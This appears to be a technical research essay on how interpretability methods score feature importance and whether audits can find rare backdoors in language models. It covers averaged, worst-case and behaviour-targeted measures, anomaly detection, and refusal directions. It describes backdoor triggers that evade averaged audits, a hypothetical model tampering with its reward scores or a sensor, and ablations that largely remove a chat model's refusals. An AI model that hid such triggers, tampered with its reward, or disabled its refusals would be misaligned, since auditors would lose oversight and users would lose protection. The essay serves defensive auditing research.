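Behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training is harder for the argument to handle. Let $f(x')$ be the model's output on such an input, for instance the log-probability of a particular token. The step that lowered the loss on the batch also changes this output, by approximately

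$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta L$$

The change at $x'$ can have either sign, and because $x'$ is never in the training data, the loss doesn't measure whether the change was good. Such changes are usually what make models useful, since models have to handle new inputs. But two models can have the same average loss on every available dataset and still behave differently on other inputs.

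A model might learn during training to work out what the people scoring its answers want. Because this lowers the loss, the features involved rank high in importance on ordinary data. If the model later gets access to the file where the scores are stored, which never happened in training, and changes them, the features behind this behaviour will already have been near the top of the ranking. An auditor reading about those features would have correctly concluded that the model was paying close attention to its users.

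### A measure of progress

The most modest defence is that the share of loss explained is meant to show whether interpretability is improving, not to warn about dangerous models. Kovařík came to accept this during the discussion, so little is left to argue about on that point.

It is less clear that the measure tracks progress well. According to the essay *Dmitry's Koan*, simple statistics about runs of three or four tokens explain almost all the loss of a Llama model with 80 billion parameters, measured against a transformer with random weights. Most of the improvement over random weights comes from easy patterns, and most of what people find impressive about large models is in the small remainder. The essay concludes that one can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision. The percentage of loss explained means little without that scale, and an explanation built from token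 statistics would contain nothing about deception.

A related complaint in the discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* is that measuring recovered loss against zero ablation gives misleadingly large numbers. One alternative is effective compute, which compares the explanation to a less trained model. The two measures can give very different results. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the parts they had identified as unnecessary with their method, their four-layer model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. Measured against uniform guessing, that still recovers about 98% of the model's improvement, but the original model had already reached that loss after about 27% of its training.

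A decomposition can also score perfectly and be uninformative. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with a separate component for every training example, each built to reproduce the model's output on that example. It explains the training data completely but is only a lookup table. Their method rules this out by requiring that any combination of unneeded components can be removed.

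Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, prefers to judge methods by how well they work on particular tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that SAEs were quite good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model, but that simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate. Auditors searching for an unknown backdoor don't know which concept to look for, so SAEs may well be useful to them. They would then have to find out in practice how to choose which SAE features to read, because how well an SAE reconstructs ordinary text doesn't settle that.

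Explanations based on averages can even help detect rare behaviours when they occur. Another reply to Kovařík points to mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when a model produces an output through an unusual internal mechanism. As awestover explains in *MAD Agenda*, the output may look fine, for example because the model has tampered with a sensor. The detector needs an account of how the model normally works, and flags inputs on which that account fails. The account can omit a backdoor that has never fired, because the omission would make the backdoor stand out when it did. But this only works once the trigger arrives, and an audit is supposed to find the backdoor before then.

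### Where the average still works

Averaged importance still describes well what a model does most of the time, which is what Braun and colleagues wanted it for. It can help researchers compare explanations of the same model, as long as they use the same data and baseline, and it can help auditors find the parts behind misbehaviour as common as flattery. It can also help define the normal behaviour that an anomaly detector needs. But an auditor shouldn't use it to decide which features are safe to ignore. A feature that scores near zero could be dead, but it could also be a backdoor that hasn't been triggered or a detector that checks every input. Explaining 99.9% of the loss doesn't rule out the last two.

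## The case for worst-case importance

Averaged importance multiplies the size of a feature's effect by how often the effect occurs. One remedy is to score each feature by its largest effect, however rarely it occurs. The main argument for this is that rare inputs may not stay rare. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso imagine researchers who edit a reward model to fit human values better, then use it to score another model's answers during training. Training pushes the other model towards whatever scores well, so it may end up in the unusual cases where the edit fails.

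### Two kinds of worst case

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for two different searches. One keeps the feature fixed and looks for the input on which ablating it matters most:

$$W(f)=\max_{x\in X}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{\setminus f}(x)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs searched. If $X$ contains the trigger, the backdoor feature from the earlier example scores 10 nats and the comma feature scores 0.05, regardless of the trigger's frequency $p$.

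The other search keeps the input fixed and looks for the most damaging set of parts to ablate. It starts from an explanation that lists some parts, $S(x)$, as unnecessary on the input $x$, and it tries subsets $A$ of that list:

$$V(x)=\max_{A\subseteq S(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{\setminus A}(x)\big)$$

A large $V(x)$ means some combination of the parts the explanation treated as unimportant does matter. But if a feature is inactive on $x$, setting it to zero changes nothing, whether alone or together with other parts. A search over ablations on ordinary text can therefore be extremely thorough and still miss a backdoor that is inactive on that text.

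Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two kinds of robustness for circuits. A circuit is input-robust if it stays close to the full model on every input in some region while the rest of the network is held at fixed values. It is patching-robust if it stays close on a given set of inputs, whichever input in the region supplies the values for the rest of the network. They prove these properties with a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region. To check input-robustness, they join a copy of the circuit to the original network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

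On four image-recognition tasks, circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs were input-robust only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, while circuits chosen with the verifier always were. The verifier's circuits weren't much larger. On one task they averaged 19.2 filters, compared with 16.5 for the circuits chosen by sampling, though each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. Similarly, circuits found with zero or mean replacement were patching-robust only 33.3% to 63.3% of the time.

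Requiring robustness to both inputs and patching also helps in finding a minimal circuit. Adding a part to a faithful circuit can normally make it unfaithful, for instance when the new part cancels an old one. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must be robust to inputs and patching at once, provided the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of values from the patching region is also allowed. A simple procedure that removes one part at a time then ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful.

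These guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods around particular images. A trigger such as a bright sticker in the corner changes a few pixels a lot, so a triggered image would probably lie outside those neighbourhoods. Verifiers also can't yet handle the most advanced models. For language models, researchers have had to sample.

### Circuits on their worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took three circuits from earlier research. The indirect-object circuit, in GPT-2 small, predicts the recipient's name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences about an event that lasted from one year to a later one. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next.

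They ran each circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from a second input of the same kind, then measured the KL divergence from the full model. This divergence measures the combined importance of everything the circuit leaves out. For each circuit, they drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacement inputs and tested all million pairs. They also ran a gentler version in which the two inputs had to match in most respects, as in the original studies. In the indirect-object sentences, for example, the place and the object had to be the same.

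| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL (nats) | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The matched pairs show how an average can hide much worse results. On these pairs, the indirect-object circuit has a mean of 0.59 nats, but its worst result is 15 times as large. In the worst cases, the model predicts the right recipient and the circuit confidently predicts the giver. The maximum of 14.64 nats is a weaker example because the mean under those conditions, 5.15 nats, already shows that the circuit is a poor substitute for the model.

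Part of each maximum comes from the replacement values. When any pairing was allowed, half of the ten worst indirect-object pairs took their replacements from one sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs took theirs from one function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit then tended to predict "file" even though it wasn't in the prompt. This looks like spoofing, so the maximum over pairs is a worst case over both inputs and ablations.

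There was also a pattern in the inputs. The indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, which accounted for six of the ten worst pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts outside the circuit lie dormant in most sentences and become active when romantic objects appear. That would make them rather like a backdoor feature, except that they aren't rare. The dataset had only eight objects, drawn with equal probability, so a quarter of the sentences involved a kiss or a necklace. (The other four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball, which is harder to explain.)

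### How many samples a percentile needs

No sample can show that a maximum is final, because the next input might be worse. A high percentile is easier to bound. Suppose an auditor wants an upper bound on the percentile $q$, say $q=0.99$, of a feature's effects. They take $n$ independent samples, sort them, and use the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (q+\epsilon)n\rceil$ and $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. Each sample has probability $q$ of falling below the true percentile, and the bound fails only if at least $k$ of them do. The probability that the bound holds is therefore

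$$F_{\mathrm{Binom}}(k-1;\,n,\,q)$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the binomial distribution. With a margin of 0.005, it takes 1,049 samples to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236. The million pairs in the experiment count for much less than a million samples, because they reuse the same 1,000 inputs. Treating them as 1,000 independent samples gives a bound on the 99th percentile with about 93% confidence.

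These numbers are encouragingly small, but the percentiles are too low to help with a rare backdoor. A feature that is active on one input in a million has an effect of zero at the 99.99th percentile, however many samples the auditor takes. The comma feature, active on 1% of inputs, has an effect of 0.05 nats at the same percentile. An auditor who ranked features this way would rank the backdoor feature equal to dead features. To catch it, they would need a percentile above 99.9999, and bounding the effect at that percentile takes at least three million samples, as many as it takes to see the trigger once.

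Using the maximum avoids having to choose a percentile but makes the results more sensitive to measurement errors. Ablating each of 46,080 features on 10,000 inputs takes about 460 million measurements. If a bad replacement value produced a false reading of 10 nats once in ten million measurements, about 46 features would wrongly appear at the top of the list. Each of those errors would add only 0.001 nats to an average over 10,000 inputs.

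### Do circuits explain a model's mistakes?

An average can easily hide a model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name in 884. A circuit that always preferred the right name would match the model on more than 99% of the sentences but explain none of the model's mistakes.

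The circuits that researchers have found come fairly close to this. Under mean ablation, four circuits, one found by hand and three by automated methods, agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit found by hand reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes, although it scored 0.956 on a standard measure of faithfulness, where 1 means full recovery of the model's average preference for the right name.

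Rarity only partly explains why circuits tend to reproduce mistakes less well than correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in one automated search, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In one test with hard science questions, mistakes made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the mistakes. Models also tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in a circuit can then change the answer. Comparing equally close calls narrowed several of the gaps in the multiple-choice tests, but not those for the indirect-object circuits. One docstring circuit was an exception, reproducing mistakes slightly better than correct answers (69.4% against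 65.6%).

The most useful result for an auditor is about what the circuits had left out. Zhang and colleagues started from the hand-found circuit, searched for attention-head outputs at particular positions that would restore the mistakes, and added 63 of them. On new sentences, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. The object mattered here too. When they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with information from the word "snack", the circuit went back to giving the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. This fits the observation about kisses and necklaces, although the experiment doesn't show which property of the object is responsible.

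Some parts of the model mattered on fewer than one sentence in a hundred, and standard methods had dropped them. Researchers found these parts by analysing those sentences separately. But they could pick out the sentences because they knew the right answers, and mistakes in this task are almost 9,000 times more common than a trigger that appears in one input in a million.

### Whether unusual inputs use different parts

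An explanation can fail on an unusual input because the model uses different parts to handle that input, or because the measurement is unreliable there. Only the first kind of failure leads an auditor to something hidden.

Models sometimes use different parts for inputs that seem alike. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box. Each task's circuit was nearly useless on the other task, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. But a single circuit found on an even mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. It combined parts of both circuits, which could not be detected from its good scores. They then compared variants of the same task, such as asking about the first or the eighth object in a list. In only 43 of 136 pairs did each variant's circuit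 work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

These methods average each connection's score over the dataset. In an even mixture, both mechanisms score high enough to be included in the circuit, but a mechanism used on one example in a million would be left out.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same dependence on wording. In GPT-2 small, sentences built from different templates to test subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped. The researchers doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found, because nobody can list every way to phrase the task.

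But they also think most extreme scores on individual inputs are harmless. The usual faithfulness score is the change in output produced by the circuit divided by the change produced by the full model. Suppose the model changes a probability by 0.90 and the circuit changes it by 0.87. The score is 0.97, which is nearly perfect. If the model changes it by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.04, the gap is still 0.03, but the score is 4. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tended to occur where the model's change was small. This is a good reason not to take the maximum of a ratio. The problem doesn't affect the earlier results, because KL divergence isn't divided by the model's change, and Zhang and colleagues counted matching answers.

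Rare words alone don't seem to make a model use different parts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the prompt. They found 75 circuits in five models, using tokens from four frequency ranges and a mixed sample. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked on the other's tokens. A core shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The apparent specialisation came from the search method, which selected among connections that worked equally well.

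To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and answer from memory". This is close to how a backdoor works, and the tests found both mechanisms when given examples of both cues. A rare input that asks for an ordinary computation may well use ordinary parts of the model, but a trigger switches the model to a different computation. These experiments could detect that switch once the data included the trigger.

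### Between the mean and the maximum

Auditors don't have to choose between a mean that ignores rare effects and a maximum that depends on a single measurement. The tilted mean lies between them. For a positive number $t$, called the tilt, it is

$$T_t(f)=\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\Big[e^{\,t\,\mathrm{KL}(M(x)\|M_{\setminus f}(x))}\Big]$$

The exponential gives large effects much more weight, and the logarithm converts the result back to nats. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) study the same formula on a model's training losses in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. The formula approaches the mean as $t$ goes to zero and the maximum as $t$ goes to infinity. It also rises steadily with $t$, as *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes, and for a whole population it equals entropic risk, a measure that dates back to 1972 work on risky decisions.

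For a feature that changes the output by $\Delta$ nats on a fraction $p$ of inputs and does nothing elsewhere, the formula becomes

$$T_t(f)=\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\big(1+p\,(e^{t\Delta}-1)\big)$$

The backdoor feature has $p=0.000001$ and $\Delta=10$, and the comma feature has $p=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.05$.

| Score | Backdoor feature (nats) | Comma feature (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ($t\to 0$) | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
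| $t=0.5$ | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| $t=1$ | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| $t=2$ | 3.1 | 0.0005 |
| $t=5$ | 7.2 | 0.0006 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.05 |

The backdoor feature overtakes the comma feature at a tilt of about 0.57. At $t=1$, the backdoor feature scores over 40 times as high as the comma feature, whereas under the plain mean it scores 50 times lower. The comma feature's score hardly changes, because its effects are all small.

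The right tilt depends on how rare the trigger is and how strong its effect is, and an auditor knows neither. At $t=1$, the backdoor feature would score only 0.00002 if the trigger were a thousand times rarer, and it would need a tilt of about 1.35 to outscore the commas. A weaker backdoor, with the original trigger but an effect of 2 nats, would score 0.000006. A feature begins to stand out roughly when $t\Delta$ approaches $\ln(1/p)$, which is 13.8 for one input in a million. Choosing a tilt therefore means deciding how rare a behaviour can be, and how strong it must be, to count. An auditor could calculate the score at several tilts from the same measurements with almost no extra computation.

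Li and colleagues also relate the tilted loss to two measures from finance. Value-at-Risk is a percentile, with the weakness already described. Conditional Value-at-Risk is the average over the worst cases beyond a percentile. Over the worst 0.01% of inputs, it gives 0.1 nats for the backdoor feature and 0.05 for the comma feature, but over the worst 1% it gives 0.001 and 0.05. So it involves the same decision in another form. (Muhamed and colleagues use a tilted loss for a different purpose, to train their specialised SAEs.)

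None of these measures helps if the sample contains no trigger. Tilting only reweights the effects an auditor has measured, and without a trigger every measured effect of the backdoor feature is zero. Every exponential is then 1, so the score is zero whatever the tilt. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, 99 out of 100 audits had no trigger in their sample. In the remaining audit, the score at $t=1$ jumps to 1.16, more than 50 times its true value. Averaged over all 100 audits, the score is about 0.012, roughly half its true value, whereas the plain mean is right on average.

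### Searching for the worst ablation

The most developed search over ablations is part of adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method Bushnaq and colleagues use to split up a model's weights. They wanted explanations of single inputs that they could combine into an explanation of the whole model, which works only if the parts an explanation leaves out have no effect in any combination.

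Besides the simple parts, the sum for each weight matrix $W$ includes a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta_W$$

The network that predicts importance gives each part a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. The model then runs with each part multiplied by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength between zero and full, depending on $r_c$. If the importances are right, the choice of $r_c$ shouldn't matter.

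Training tests this in two ways. One picks each $r_c$ at random. The other is an attack that uses gradient ascent, adjusting the values of $r_c$ step by step to increase the KL divergence from the original model. Training then changes the parts and the importances to reduce the divergence. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random choices alone, they got decompositions for which an attack could make the model's output worse than random.

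Trying combinations also reveals parts that cancel each other out. If two parts push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, but removing only one changes the output a lot, so VPD has to count both as important. Like zero ablation, trying combinations could expose a backdoor in which a constant signal suppresses the bad behaviour. The attack can remove that signal alone, so both the signal and the part it suppresses should get high importance on ordinary inputs.

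The method always gives the remainder an importance of zero. Otherwise, it could leave difficult computations in the remainder and still produce a tidy set of parts. The attack can remove any fraction of the remainder, and a further penalty keeps the remainder small.

The method penalises how often each part is important, as well as how many parts each input needs. The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency itself. If a part is important at a fraction $\phi$ of the $N$ positions in a batch, and not at all elsewhere, this penalty is approximately $\phi\log_2(1+\phi N)$. A part needed at half of all positions therefore adds about half a unit more to the penalty than two parts that are each needed at a quarter. This favours splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs. Very rare parts also add little to the penalty, which should in principle make it easier to isolate a backdoor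 in its own part.

Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 parts for their 67-million-parameter model, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. By the end, 9,972 parts had a mean importance above 0.000001, the cutoff for counting as alive, and an average token position needed 205 of them.

The decomposition held up against weak attacks but not strong ones. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original, so after 320 steps the attacked model is confidently wrong. This happens even though the attack can weaken parts only to the extent that they are unimportant according to the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, and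 describe their attack as relatively primitive.

### How much robustness is too much

They also point out that demanding complete robustness would be a mistake, because an attack can exploit the noise from idle circuits. In the earlier example with 10,000 idle circuits, this raised the total noise from about 0.1 to about 5. A decomposition could therefore fail a test of complete robustness even if it hadn't missed any mechanism.

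They solve this by making the attack use the same values of $r_c$ for every sequence in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. The attack can then no longer fit its values to the noise on one sequence. With 128 sequences in a batch, as in their evaluation, and noise that is independent between sequences, the average push in the example falls from 5 to about 0.35. A systematic mistake, such as calling a part unimportant when many inputs need it, does just as much damage as before. They think this is closer to practice, because someone who edits a model uses one edit for all inputs.

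VPD's attack maximises the average divergence over the batch, so it takes the worst case over ablations but the mean over inputs. For an auditor, this makes the test less sensitive to rare behaviour. If one of the 65,536 token positions in the evaluation batch contained a trigger, and the attack could change the output there by 10 nats, that would add only 0.00015 nats to the average. The attack reaches 0.83 nats in 20 steps by other means. Choosing ablations separately for each input would give the attack more freedom to affect the triggered one, but it would also bring back the noise that a shared choice avoids, and the method would still average the results.

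### A backdoor that isn't in the data

Suppose someone applied VPD to a backdoored model using only clean data. If the backdoor's weights contribute nothing without the trigger, removing them in VPD's attack makes no difference to the result. The masks can weaken a part but can't strengthen it, so they can't create an effect that isn't already there. The importance penalty would then push these weights' importance to zero everywhere.

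The weights can't disappear, because the parts and the remainder always add up to the original matrices. They might stay in the remainder, end up in parts that count as dead, or become mixed into a live part that does something ordinary. The penalty on the remainder's size makes the first outcome less likely, but nothing in the training objective favours one of the other two over the other. The last would be the worst for an auditor, who would read examples of the part's ordinary behaviour and have no reason to suspect that it does anything else.

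The prospects are better if the trigger appears in the data, say at one token position in a million. Bushnaq and colleagues trained on about 13 billion positions, so the trigger would occur about 13,000 times. But a part needed only at those positions would be right at the cutoff for counting as alive. Each occurrence would also have little influence, because an error of 10 nats at one position adds only about 0.0003 nats to the average for a training batch.

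All of this is reasoning from the method's design, since Bushnaq and colleagues didn't decompose a model with a known backdoor. It does suggest that an auditor could search the dead parts and the remainder for unusually large weights. Something other than the data used in the decomposition would have to explain them. A harmless skill that the data didn't exercise, such as knowledge of a rare language, would also leave large weights there.

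## The case for measuring importance against a chosen behaviour

An auditor is rarely curious about a model's output in general. They want to know whether the model writes insecure code, say, or favours one country, and they can build that question into the measurement. Behaviour-targeted importance replaces the KL divergence with a score for one behaviour, and replaces ordinary text with inputs chosen for that behaviour:

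$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_B}\big[m(x)-m_{\setminus f}(x)\big]$$

Here $D_B$ is the set of chosen inputs, $m(x)$ is the score on the intact model (for example, the log-probability of an insecure line of code), and $m_{\setminus f}(x)$ is the score with $f$ ablated.

Suppose every input in $D_B$ contains the trigger from the earlier example, and ablating the backdoor feature lowers the score by 10 nats. The feature's importance is then 10. If the comma feature is active on 1% of these inputs and changes the score by 0.05 nats when active, its importance is 0.0005. The backdoor feature is therefore 20,000 times as important as the comma feature on these inputs, whereas on ordinary text it was a fiftieth as important. Most of the chosen inputs could lack the trigger and the backdoor feature would still rank higher, as long as the trigger appears in more than one input in 20,000, which is only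 50 times its natural rate.

Scoring features by their effect on a chosen behaviour, such as writing insecure code, filters out features that affect the output in other ways. But the backdoor feature is only active if the data contain its trigger. Without the trigger, the feature gets a score of zero, even if the score measures insecure code perfectly.

### The indirect effect

Plain ablation is a blunt tool here. Li and Subramani found that many components matter for tasks in general, and removing one of those will lower almost any score. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid this by comparing two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The behaviour is the choice of verb, and the score is $m=\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is})$. The indirect effect of a component $a$ is

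$$\mathrm{IE}=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\,\big|\,\mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For a pair of inputs, a component's indirect effect is how much the score changes when the model runs on the first input but the component is given its value from the second. A component with the same value on both inputs has an indirect effect of zero, however much the model relies on it. For a backdoor, the pair could be the same prompt with and without the trigger.

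Suppose a feature for plural nouns has the value 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". On "The teacher" the score is −3, so the model gives "is" about 20 times the probability of "are". Setting the feature to 2 there raises the score to 1, which makes "are" nearly three times as likely as "is". The feature's indirect effect is the increase of 4 in the score.

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for each feature, which is slow with tens of thousands of them. The usual shortcut, attribution patching, assumes that the score changes in a straight line:

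$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

The shortcut estimates the effect of every feature at once, using only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to get gradients. But if the score in the example follows the curve $m=-3+a+a^2/2$, its slope at 0 is 1, and the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2, half the true effect of 4. Marks and colleagues found the shortcut accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope at ten points between the feature's two values. In this example, that raises the estimate to about 4.

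Thresholds are a worse problem, and a backdoor may well have one. Suppose a feature has no effect on later layers until it exceeds 1, so that $m=-3+4\max(0,a-1)$. Raising the feature from 0 to 2 still increases $m$ by 4, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Using the slope at the triggered prompt to estimate the effect of removing the feature gives −8, when the true change is −4. Averaging the slope along the path again comes close to the right answer.

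Marks and colleagues also used the method to find a dependence on gender that they hadn't specified. They trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could tell the professions apart by gender alone. The chosen behaviour was only correct classification, and they found 67 SAE features that mattered to the classifier's accuracy. A person read these features, which revealed the dependence on gender, and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. In the worst of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses), it rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

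The score can also be a quantity inside the model. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* scores a chat model's activations along a direction linked to refusing requests, then uses the gradient of that score to find features in earlier layers that cause the refusal.

### How training data shapes the dictionary

Choosing the inputs for the ranking doesn't help if the dictionary has no entry for the behaviour. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested how much a dictionary's entries depend on the text used to train the SAE in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one was trained on general web text and the other on conversations with chatbots.

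They tested both SAEs on the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing. A good SAE should be able to build the direction from a few features that people can interpret. The chat SAE did much better. It took more than 32 web SAE features to match the direction more closely than one chat SAE feature did. The chat SAE's most relevant feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The web SAE's top features were mostly active in places with no clear link to refusal, such as line breaks in text about chemistry. In a test on 100 harmful requests, the model also answered more of them when the chat SAE's closest feature was removed than when the web SAE's was.

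The usual averages barely showed this. On chat data, the web SAE explained 75.4% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE 81.2%. Kissane and colleagues suspect that requests for harmful help are too rare on the web for the SAE to learn a feature for them, which fits the model of Michaud and colleagues. The SAE's training data mattered more than which version of Qwen it was trained on. An SAE trained on chat data with the Qwen model before its chat training did better than one trained on web text with the chat model.

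Kissane and colleagues tested one small model with one SAE per dataset, and SAEs vary by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs differing only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features. But the older type of SAE that Kissane and colleagues used is more stable, and the gap they found was large.

Later work suggests that a web SAE may spread refusal over many features instead of missing it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained an SAE on web text with the original version of Gemma-2-2B and applied it to the chat version. They picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests. The best combination of these features matched the refusal direction poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. But removing that combination reduced the share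 of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the refusal direction itself. Combinations of fewer than 32 features gave much weaker control over refusal.

So the general dictionary contained what controls refusal, and harmful prompts were enough to find it. But an auditor who scored features one at a time could still struggle to find it, because each of several dozen features might have only a small effect alone. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal involves more than a single direction. If they are right, the test also covers only part of the behaviour.

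The same approach works in other domains. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance than general SAEs of the same size, and had features for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. An auditor can also keep a general SAE and extend it. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE on the first one's errors in the chosen domain, then adds their outputs.

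Narrower data helps only up to a point. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts disguised to get past a model's refusals. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of disguise that weren't in its training examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap, and adding the labelled prompts to that data made no significant difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly finds that adding SAEs to simple methods doesn't consistently improve detection. Someone who has labelled examples of a behaviour and only wants to detect it may not need an SAE.

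### Specialised SAEs

An auditor with only a handful of examples can use the method of Muhamed and colleagues, who search the original training text for similar passages and then continue training a general SAE on them. In one experiment, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The resulting SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics than an SAE trained further on general text.

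Training with a tilted loss instead of the average one covered still more rare words and made the features easier to describe. But it also made them broader, and so less suitable for precise edits.

Their main result comes from the experiment with professors and nurses. Accuracy in the worst group was 88.5% with specialised SAEs, built from five biographies and 8 million retrieved tokens, compared with 76.0% with general SAEs. The specialised SAEs were trained with the ordinary average loss, so this gain of 12.5 percentage points is not evidence for the tilted loss. The gain shrank to half a point, 89.5% against 89.0%, when they retrained the classifier after removing the features.

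Even the 12.5 points may not be entirely due to the SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues used labelled data to choose which features to remove, but their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got when a person chose the features. If they reused those figures, the results being compared differ in both the SAE and how the features were chosen.

The experiment provides little evidence about backdoors. Gender appears throughout ordinary biographies, in pronouns and names, so the retrieved text would have contained many examples of it. Retrieval works because the starting examples resemble other text in the collection. A handful of requests for code wouldn't lead the search to the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", and no search will find the phrase if it isn't in the text. An auditor with one triggered prompt could use it as a starting example, but would then already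 have the trigger.

### Decomposing part of a model

Parameter decomposition can also be targeted at a chosen set of inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights that a model needs for those inputs. As in VPD, each weight matrix is a sum of simple parts and a remainder. VPD keeps the remainder small, but here it holds everything the chosen inputs don't use.

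Training alternates between the chosen inputs and general text. On the chosen inputs, an attack can weaken the catch-all by any amount, so the simple parts have to reproduce the model's output without it. On general text, the catch-all stays at full strength. Using a simple part is penalised on both kinds of input, while using the catch-all is not, so mechanisms the model uses only on general text end up in the catch-all.

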